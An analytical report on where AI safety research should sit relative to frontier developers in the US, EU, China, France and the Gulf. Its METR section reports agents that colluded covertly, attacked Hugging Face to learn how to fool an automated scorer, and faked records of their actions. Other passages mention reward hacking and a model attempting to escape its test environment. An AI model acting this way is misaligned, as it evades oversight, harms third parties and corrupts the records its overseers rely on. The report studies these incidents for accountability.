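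The drafters had to address dangers inside companies that they couldn't observe directly. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the chapter lists a model's ability to automate AI research among the sources of serious risk. Such a model could speed up its developer's work long before customers could buy it. The drafters could learn about this risk without testing an unreleased model because companies had already described it in their safety policies. One policy set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher".

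A lawyer can likewise study whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally by reading the text of the law. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that the Code addresses the issue only indirectly. By contrast, California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 is a weaker example of work done far from developers, though, because Scott Wiener wrote it while representing San Francisco in the state senate.

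The European drafters did depend on people closer to the labs. Developers commented on the drafts, and the company policies they could draw on owed much to METR's early work with Anthropic. Knowing more about how labs operate might also have helped the drafters specify how deep an evaluator's access should be, which the Code leaves vague. They could have learned this from interviews or a short visit, without moving to California. A drafter whose job depended on a developer would also have had a reason to keep the rules vague.

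### Reading 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI

Hugging Face could tell from its own servers that someone had broken in, but not why. The explanation was in OpenAI's records, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used to reconstruct what the agents were trying to do.

OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. To pass, an agent had to use a particular security hole to get a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken in. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve that way. Agents stuck on these exercises discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

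METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to fool. Only OpenAI had the agents' messages and private reasoning, which revealed the motive. Without them, an outsider would probably have guessed that the agents were after the answers.

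Even with access, the choice of records mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that read the messages but took no part in the attack. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

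The investigators could not use the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, so the table marks unreleased models as only helpful for such work. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit in six days because most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read. Compute is also marked as only helpful, because people could read the records of a smaller incident themselves.

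The Berkeley team talked to nine OpenAI researchers but had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask for data. A team in London could have done much of the same work if OpenAI had been willing to send it the transcripts. Being in Berkeley made three visits easier, but a team from abroad could have flown in for them.

The records were also imperfect evidence, because agents had faked the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. Investigators are more likely to notice a more serious forgery if they compare transcripts with messages, and both with what staff remember.

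OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven agreed questions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to assess such fixes, which could take weeks or months. They would need training records to do this. They would also need more freedom to publish, since OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100.

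One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's forum version, argued that a neutral party should have the same kind of access as America's National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates plane crashes, and airlines can't refuse it. The reader suggested that the law should force AI companies to accept such investigations after severe incidents if they won't volunteer.

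### Where being close does harm

Work on standards, law and public communication gains little from being close to a developer, and that closeness puts its independence at risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If Anthropic employees had done the grading, readers would have had good reason to ignore it. Science writing for governments doesn't require an office near a lab either. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) describe the report, which reviews published research on AI's capabilities and risks, as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

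A lab's power to block publication, which a reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentioned, also harms some work more than other work. It may frustrate someone training a production model, but she can still make the model safer. Someone whose job is to warn the public can't do it if her employer keeps her quiet. Supporters of working at labs reply that an insider will see danger first and can raise the alarm. A critic of such jobs sympathises with this idea but doubts it in the post *Several promising software engineers have asked me*. An insider who spoke out would also risk her job.

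People who investigate incidents or check a company's internal safeguards have to work inside the company, because the evidence is there. They can protect their independence by refusing the company's money, keeping the right to publish, and staying only as long as an investigation lasts. A short stay gives them less time to become friends with the staff, but also less time to learn from them.

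## Following frontier development to China

China is the first serious test of the idea that safety work should follow frontier development. Its leading developers are only months behind the American ones, and few Western safety researchers live near any of them. The developers are also spread out, with Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres from DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou.

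### What Chinese developers disclose

Most of these companies describe their safety work in general terms. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it assesses safety and has testers attack its models throughout development. It also advises users to restrict what AI agents may do and to require human approval for significant actions. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, and Tencent has a framework covering data, algorithms and operations. Mint gives no test scores for any of them and doesn't mention Xiaomi. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments by March 2025.

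ByteDance has gone further. By October 2026 its research unit, Seed, had formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and was hiring ten researchers for it, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The posts are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised the team as much computing power as its frontier model teams get. OpenAI reportedly failed to keep a similar commitment to its Superalignment team, so it is too early to judge Seed's promise.

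Z.ai has disclosed the most about a single release. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026, it gave access first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group of users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

The companies say much less about what goes wrong. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, writes that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Their technical papers do report some problems, including agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and agents that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking another organisation. That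 may never have happened in China, but outsiders would not necessarily hear about it, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

### Who does safety work in China

China already has several organisations that work on AI safety, though the largest also do many other things. The table covers the main ones and draws largely on ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

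| Organisation | City | What it is | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing | Independent social enterprise | Risk-monitoring platform, joint frameworks, reports on the field |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | State-backed lab that also builds the InternLM models | Frontier risk framework, test reports, a safety platform called Shu'an |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing | State-backed lab that also trains models | Bringing researchers together |
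| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing | Research institute | A set of safety tests, ForesightSafety Bench |
| CAICT | Beijing | Think tank of the industry ministry | Safety assessments of companies' models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Beijing | Network of existing institutions | Meetings, and representing China abroad |

CnAISDA is China's official counterpart to the British and American institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), it appeared in February 2025, after other countries had formed an international network of such institutes without China. ChinaTalk found that it has no budget or staff of its own and consists of people already employed at Tsinghua University, CAICT and elsewhere. Its address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua. In July 2025 it hosted the first full session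 on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

Anyone counting the staff of these organisations would have to avoid counting the same people several times. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 21 authors, 20 of whom list at least three affiliations from the same set of five Beijing organisations. One of them, Yi Zeng, lists all five.

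The universities produce much of the research. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the preceding six months, and 11 research groups that wrote a substantial share of them. Tsinghua is among the leading producers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database.

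The laboratory's best-known product is its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia and published in July 2025. A second version followed a year later. The framework defines "red lines", outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early signs that a model is getting close to one. These lines cover hacking, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control, among other dangers. The laboratory has tested many models for such risks. Concordia did the biological and chemical tests for the first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for patching security holes automatically.

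In November 2026, Concordia and Z.ai adapted the framework to models that anyone can download. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain, a company that keeps its model closed can assess it as customers will use it, with filters running. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should assess what a skilled and well-funded attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous in an open one. The result puts each model in one of three zones:

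- Green: the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- Red: the developer should suspend the release.

These recommendations do not oblige Z.ai to hold a model back. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk more than a closed release does.

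### Very little independent money

ChinaTalk's main conclusion is that independent safety work in China has almost no money. It estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion for all causes in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. If Chinese donors were as keen on AI safety as Western ones, in proportion to total giving, the field would get roughly

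$250 million × 21/557 ≈ $9 million to $600 million × 21/557 ≈ $23 million

a year. This is a generous estimate, since it treats all Western safety money as American. Even so, the upper figure is about a third of what donors committed to METR alone in six months. In practice companies provide most Chinese donations, and the money goes mainly to established causes such as health and education.

Some firms sell safety services instead. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that help companies get AI products onto the government's list of approved services, which had more than 6,000 entries. Firms that earn their income from this work have a reason to study the regulator's requirements, which may have little to do with whether an agent could escape its owner's control.

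### Would living there bring access or know-how?

Researchers can examine a model whose weights are public without living in Beijing, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. Open weights also help Chinese organizations outside the labs. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, recently assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model and found it much safer than earlier versions, although it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones.

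Training records and unreleased models are harder to reach. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But no current rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab during development. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. The committee warned of models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and asked developers to check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance.

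METR has no legal right to its place at Anthropic, so a Chinese developer could offer evaluators a similar place at any time. ByteDance has said it will seek independent validation through academic and institutional partners. Such arrangements will matter more if Chinese companies stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship model, because evaluators would then have to ask developers for access they used to get by downloading the models.

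Short visits can transfer some know-how. In May 2026, a group of American and British experts and writers spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Alibaba Cloud and others. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by one of the visitors, describes engineers eager to exchange technical knowledge, especially with Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects. It also warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. One person the group met told The Beijing News anonymously that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

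Other know-how is in published papers. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote about reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Colville quotes the team's conclusion that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal, not a fixable bug. Researchers can use that finding as easily in Edinburgh as in Hangzhou.

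### Recruits, and who listens to them

The best reason to build capacity in China is that many able people already live there and have nowhere to do safety work. ChinaTalk's writer met plenty of them while living in Beijing. They had little to apply for beyond underfunded doctoral places and a handful of jobs, and people around them expected them to find a "real" job eventually. Creating a post in Beijing might therefore add a researcher to the field, whereas filling one in Berkeley often means hiring from another safety group. This argument has little to do with being near a developer and would apply equally to a Chinese city with good universities and no AI companies.

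Influence over AI developers in China comes largely through the state. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. His staff can therefore easily reach the people who write the standards. CAICT also has some influence, and it invites companies to register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For a researcher who wants to affect several developers at once, the main reason to be in Beijing may be access to the government, as it is in Washington.

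There is much less evidence that local researchers have changed what a particular developer does. The best candidate is Z.ai. Three of its employees wrote the open-weight framework with five people from Concordia, and the framework cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. But the release came three months before the framework, and Tse and colleagues don't say that Concordia had anything to do with it. Concordia may have influenced Z.ai's thinking through its 2024 report on responsible open-sourcing, but so may many others who recommended staged release.

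Other changes seem to have had different causes. Moonshot reviewed its Kimi models after AI researchers got them to reveal how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, but Mint doesn't say whether those researchers were in China. Moonshot and Tencent weakened their models' hacking abilities while the government was considering export limits. Z.ai took down its public list of security holes that GLM-5.3 had found and says it will publish future findings through state databases. There is no documented case of safety researchers in China persuading a developer to delay a release or train a model differently.

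### Obstacles on both sides

A Western funder can't simply pay for more independent groups. The 2016 Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. ChinaTalk cites Shawn Shieh's finding that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to 80–90% at home. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

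State funding reflects the state's priorities. A young American researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that interests neither the US government nor any lab, while China's state-centred system is more hierarchical and credentialed. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. China's rules for public AI services cover political control of content as well as technical risks, so a foreign group that helped a developer comply with them could end up helping with censorship.

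Secrecy could make it dangerous to work inside a Chinese lab. In July 2026, officials discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese companies' proprietary model technology, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). If this became law, an evaluator who took home notes on a training run might risk prison, whereas one in San Francisco would more likely risk a lawsuit. Chinese engineers might also be more reluctant to discuss their work at conferences abroad.

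RANE reports that in June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5. While such a ban lasts, a safety researcher in Beijing can't compare a Chinese model with the best American ones or use them to run her experiments. American restrictions on advanced chips also limit her compute.

### What Chinese researchers consider urgent

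Many of the concerns in China would be familiar to AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that an agent can do harm at any point during a task, not only through its final answer. Reinforcement learning can lead it to strategies its developers never expected, including some that cross boundaries people have set. He therefore wants both better training and outside monitoring of agents as they run, and he expects supervision to extend to AI systems that help build their successors.

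Concordia AI's own tests point to a similar gap. According to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the organization reported in May 2026 that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, several models had crossed one of Concordia's main warning thresholds.

Views in China differ on how much weight to give loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

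Chinese researchers also tend to see openness as a benefit in its own right. Tse and colleagues credit open weights with spreading control over AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies, and with helping poorer regions adapt models to their needs. Proposals to slow down are less welcome, at least in the state press. China Daily called Dario Amodei's appeal for slower development a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, policy researcher Kendra Schaefer says China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A Western group that came to Beijing mainly to promote a slowdown would probably find few partners.

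### Scientists and governments at a distance

Researchers can exchange a good deal without moving to China. In 2026, Concordia held workshops on open-weight risk in Paris and, with the American group FAR.AI, in Shanghai. Stephen Casper, a foreign researcher who led the work on black-box audits, commented on the framework that Concordia wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai. This gave him a chance to influence the document while they were writing it, and he didn't need a Chinese employer or a registered office.

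Government talks have moved more slowly. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated an earlier round partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the Americans treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance. The two countries announced another dialogue in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the official statements, both reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council "in November". The Americans called the subject superintelligence, while the Chinese called it AI.

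US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the US and China expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel was still under development the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The two presidents remained far apart on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place.

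Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, writing in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, doubts the channel will be much use, because China has difficulty sharing information during crises. Schaefer likewise expects Beijing to withhold information after a major incident, as it did over COVID-19.

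Exchange of this kind is cheap and avoids most of the legal obstacles, but it does not give anyone access to training runs. Chinese institutions are better placed to get that access, and they can train the people who would use it. For now, foreign supporters can probably do more through joint research, workshops and places for Chinese students on training programmes abroad than by opening offices in Beijing.

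### Would this help a rival?

The main objection is that safety work in China could make Chinese models more capable. A developer could use Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking scenarios to find out whether its model is dangerous, or as exercises to make the model a better hacker. Reducing reward hacking makes an agent more trustworthy and more useful to paying customers. People who believe the American lead gives American labs time to be careful see any help that narrows it as a drawback. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

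In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two countries can limit what they discuss. They propose that experts exchange testing protocols and methods for assessing and reducing risk, and leave export controls and access to advanced American models out of the talks. Americans also have their own reasons to want safer Chinese models. According to Trivium, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, so a flaw in a Chinese model can end up in American products.

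The reply is strongest for incident warnings and for tests of whether safeguards work, because these reveal little about how to build a better model. It is weaker for training methods, where safety and usefulness are hard to separate. Much of the research on training methods is public, and explaining a published paper to engineers in Beijing gives away no secret, but it may still save them time, as talking to someone with a working laser did for the laboratories Collins studied. A foreign researcher who wants to help should therefore consider how much a conversation would speed up the developer's other work, even when everything she plans to say is already in print.

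## Following frontier development to France and the Gulf

London is the only city outside California where many safety organisations have gathered near a frontier developer. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. But the timing makes it doubtful that the organisations came because of DeepMind. For years, the best-known British safety research outside the company was at university institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was older than DeepMind. Apollo Research, the shared office LISA and the government's AI Security Institute all date from 2023, thirteen years after DeepMind was founded.

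ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, had alarmed politicians and donors. The British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became the institute, and private money for the field was growing too. Because public and private funding grew at the same time, nobody can say how much of London's growth the government caused. Apollo's best-known projects have been with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't have chosen London mainly to be near its partners.

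DeepMind still mattered as a source of staff. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left it to become the institute's chief scientist, and researchers who want to stay in London can change employers without moving house. Most likely, the universities and DeepMind supplied the people, and new funding then created other places for them to work.

### How far behind Mistral is

Paris has had a serious AI developer since Mistral AI started in 2023. Its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion parameters. Mistral previewed the model through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. It published them on the 29th, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence lets anyone adapt the model, but companies need Mistral's permission to sell it as a service.

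Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 44.8 and 43.6, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells for a hundredth of Astra's price, scored 38.1. Large 4 did better than Astra on a test of legal work and much worse on one that involves operating a computer by typed commands. Mistral was still training the model at the time, so the published version may score higher. But it is probably further behind the American leaders than the best Chinese open models, which trail by about six months.

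The gap may be smaller in hacking, which matters more for safety than legal work does. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral told customers Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in the Cybench benchmark, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored near zero. The closed models scored so low because they refused parts of the task, so the comparison doesn't measure what they could do. More usefully, ITPro adds that Large 4 came in the top five on an independent index of how well models fix security flaws.

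Mistral achieved this with little compute. *La start-up française Mistral AI dévoile un aperçu de Mistral Large 4* puts the training run at about 4,000 Nvidia processors for two months, drawing around 10 megawatts. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana has about a hundred times as much power. RTÉ reported that Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. If it meets those targets, it will have roughly as much power in 2030 as the largest American site has now. A safety group that opens in Paris to be near the frontier is therefore relying on construction staying on schedule as well as on Mistral's researchers.

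### Mistral's safety work and its critics

In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images for harmful content. A developer writes a rule as a question, such as whether a message asks for help with making a weapon, and Shieldstral returns the probability that the answer is yes, so the developer can change the rule without retraining the model. *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral* points out that outside evaluators have not confirmed Mistral's claims about its accuracy, and that a badly worded question makes the filter work poorly. A filter also does nothing about a model's own aims, and a user who runs Large 4 on her own machines can leave the filter out.

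Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it has measured for an open model, but acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral told Reuters the model had tried to get out of its test environment, and that the company had expected the attempt and prevented it. An outside investigator would want the transcripts of that attempt, which don't come with the weights.

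The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies for managing risk, behind three Chinese developers. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, had not answered its questionnaire. In Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral replied that the ranking penalises open-weight models, whose users choose their own safeguards. That may explain part of the low score, but the three Chinese developers also publish weights and still ranked higher.

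Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses the worries that motivate most of the safety field. In May 2026, the company announced that it was working towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. Asked whether such a system could escape control and endanger humanity, Mensch said the idea made no sense at all, because people can always unplug it, according to Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026). He calls safety a major concern, but by safety he means that models should do what their users tell them to do. In *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, he argues that American companies use the safety debate to hide their negligence. Even if she lives near Mistral's office, a researcher who works on loss of control may find fewer people to talk to there than at Anthropic.

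### What Mistral's neighbours can see

France's official safety institute, INESIA, has existed since February 2025. It brings together four public bodies without being a legal entity of its own, according to Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*. The four are:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the computer science research institute
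- LNE, the national measurement laboratory
- PEReN, a team of government experts on digital regulation

INESIA took a year to publish a work plan. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes its eleven projects, which include tools for regulators, tests of AI agents and an independent check on developers' claims about severe risks. LeMagIT notes that people usually have to rely on developers' own assessments of hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear threats. INESIA gave no public dates for its most important results. Separately, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported in October that Inria has begun a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI.

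Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, says evaluators still need closer relations with the companies that design models. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, he argues that French researchers should develop their own private tests to give developers a reason to talk to them. He doesn't single out Mistral, and he may have had mainly American companies in mind. Still, his institute is one of the best connected in French computing, and he thinks researchers earn access by being useful. The UK institute gained access to American models in much the same way.

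Mistral gave some outsiders more access than the public preview offered. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a private interface where selected cybersecurity firms and government authorities could test the model's hacking abilities before the weights came out. news.at names Orange Cyberdefense, a French company, as one of the partners with a specialised version. It also reports Mistral saying that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is based in Athens, is testing open and closed models.

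INESIA may also have access to Mistral through the armed forces. The French defence ministry's AI agency manages an agreement the ministry signed with Mistral in January, and also helps INESIA's members develop security tests. A foreign institute couldn't easily copy that connection, but neither could a private group in Paris.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is such a group. It launched with eight employees, three freelancers and some volunteers, according to *Announcing CeSIA the French Center for AI Safety*. It trains newcomers, does some technical research and advises on policy, and it helped French YouTubers explain AI risk, in one case to three million viewers. More recently it commissioned a poll in which 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. CeSIA, which has a reason to publicise that result, reported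 it in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. It has also criticised delays to the EU's AI Act in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*.

Nearly all of this work depends on knowing French politics, speaking French and being near the government. There is no public evidence that CeSIA has any access to Mistral that a group in Edinburgh would lack, and both can download Large 4's weights.

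European law could open more of Mistral's work to evaluators. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer successfully argues otherwise. Mistral's documents don't say how Large 4 is classified, but the training figures allow a rough estimate. A processor of this type can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and two months is about 5.2 million seconds. If *u* is the share of that speed the processors achieved in practice, the total is

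4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ × *u* ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ × *u*

The run would pass the threshold if *u* was above about 19%. Large training runs often reach 30–40%, so Large 4 is probably above the threshold. Mistral would then have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the evaluators given access under the law could come from anywhere.

### Gulf developers and American tenants

Mistral presented Large 4 in Abu Dhabi. Several organisations there and in Riyadh train their own models, but none is at the frontier. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-funded research centre, makes the Falcon models. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, mentions two others: Jais, an Arabic model from a subsidiary of the technology group G42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The first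 version of K2 Think had 32 billion parameters and started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Riyadh, the state-backed company Humain develops the ALLaM Arabic models.

TII came closest in September 2023, when its Falcon 180B led a popular ranking of open models. Someone might reasonably have moved to Abu Dhabi then to work near the model's developers. But TII turned to much smaller models while other developers moved ahead. A new safety group would have lost its reason for moving there before it had found an office and hired its staff.

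American companies, however, are helping to build the data centres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes two projects that people often confuse. The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others. The table separates capacity in use from capacity that companies have only announced.

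| Site | In use | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in the UAE | About 340 megawatts on average in 2025 | |
| Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts due in 2026, not confirmed | 1 gigawatt |
| UAE–US AI Campus | Nothing confirmed | 5 gigawatts, including Stargate UAE |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | Nothing confirmed | 500 megawatts |

The first figure is the 3 terawatt-hours that the country's data centres used in 2025 divided by the hours in a year, and it includes ordinary computing. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* calls Stargate's first 200 megawatts almost finished, but at the end of October The National found it unclear how far the work had got. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that in 2025 G42 had no confirmed dates for anything beyond those 200 megawatts.

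War has made the plans less certain. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. The National cites a Reuters report that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. Splitting up the campus would make it harder to attack but could slow large training runs.

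Gulf money is also going into compute abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is partnering with Mistral and Nvidia on a campus at Fouju, near Paris. Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts two years later. So the Emirates may help bring a developer closer to the frontier without having one at home.

### Frameworks and research in the Gulf

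G42, TII and Mistral all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and what they would do to stay below it. G42 published its framework in February 2025. It sets thresholds for biological threats and hacking, and requires stronger protections for models that reach them. The framework has constrained G42 little so far, because its models are much less capable than the leading ones. It will be properly tested only if G42 has to delay a model it wants to sell.

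Some local research deals with problems that researchers in Berkeley might overlook. MBZUAI researchers have helped write datasets of questions that models should refuse to answer, including one in Arabic. A model that behaves well in English may behave worse in Arabic, or apply the wrong standard of what counts as harmful in the region. People who know the language and the region are best able to detect these problems, and they would be just as useful if Abu Dhabi had no data centres.

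### Working beside somebody else's processors

A safety researcher living near Stargate UAE would be no better placed than one in Abilene, Texas, since OpenAI's staff in San Francisco would decide what to run there and who could read the logs. She could do more by inspecting the site itself. Whoever steals a frontier model's weights gets the benefit of everything its developer spent on training, and a guard or technician with access to the machines might help a thief, so somebody has to check locks, staff and hardware in person. Inspectors could also help to enforce an agreement to limit AI development by checking that a site has as many processors as its owner declares. Mistral's run used about 2.5 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, 200 megawatts would support about 80,000 processors, so inspectors would have reason to question an owner who declared 20,000 while using all that power.

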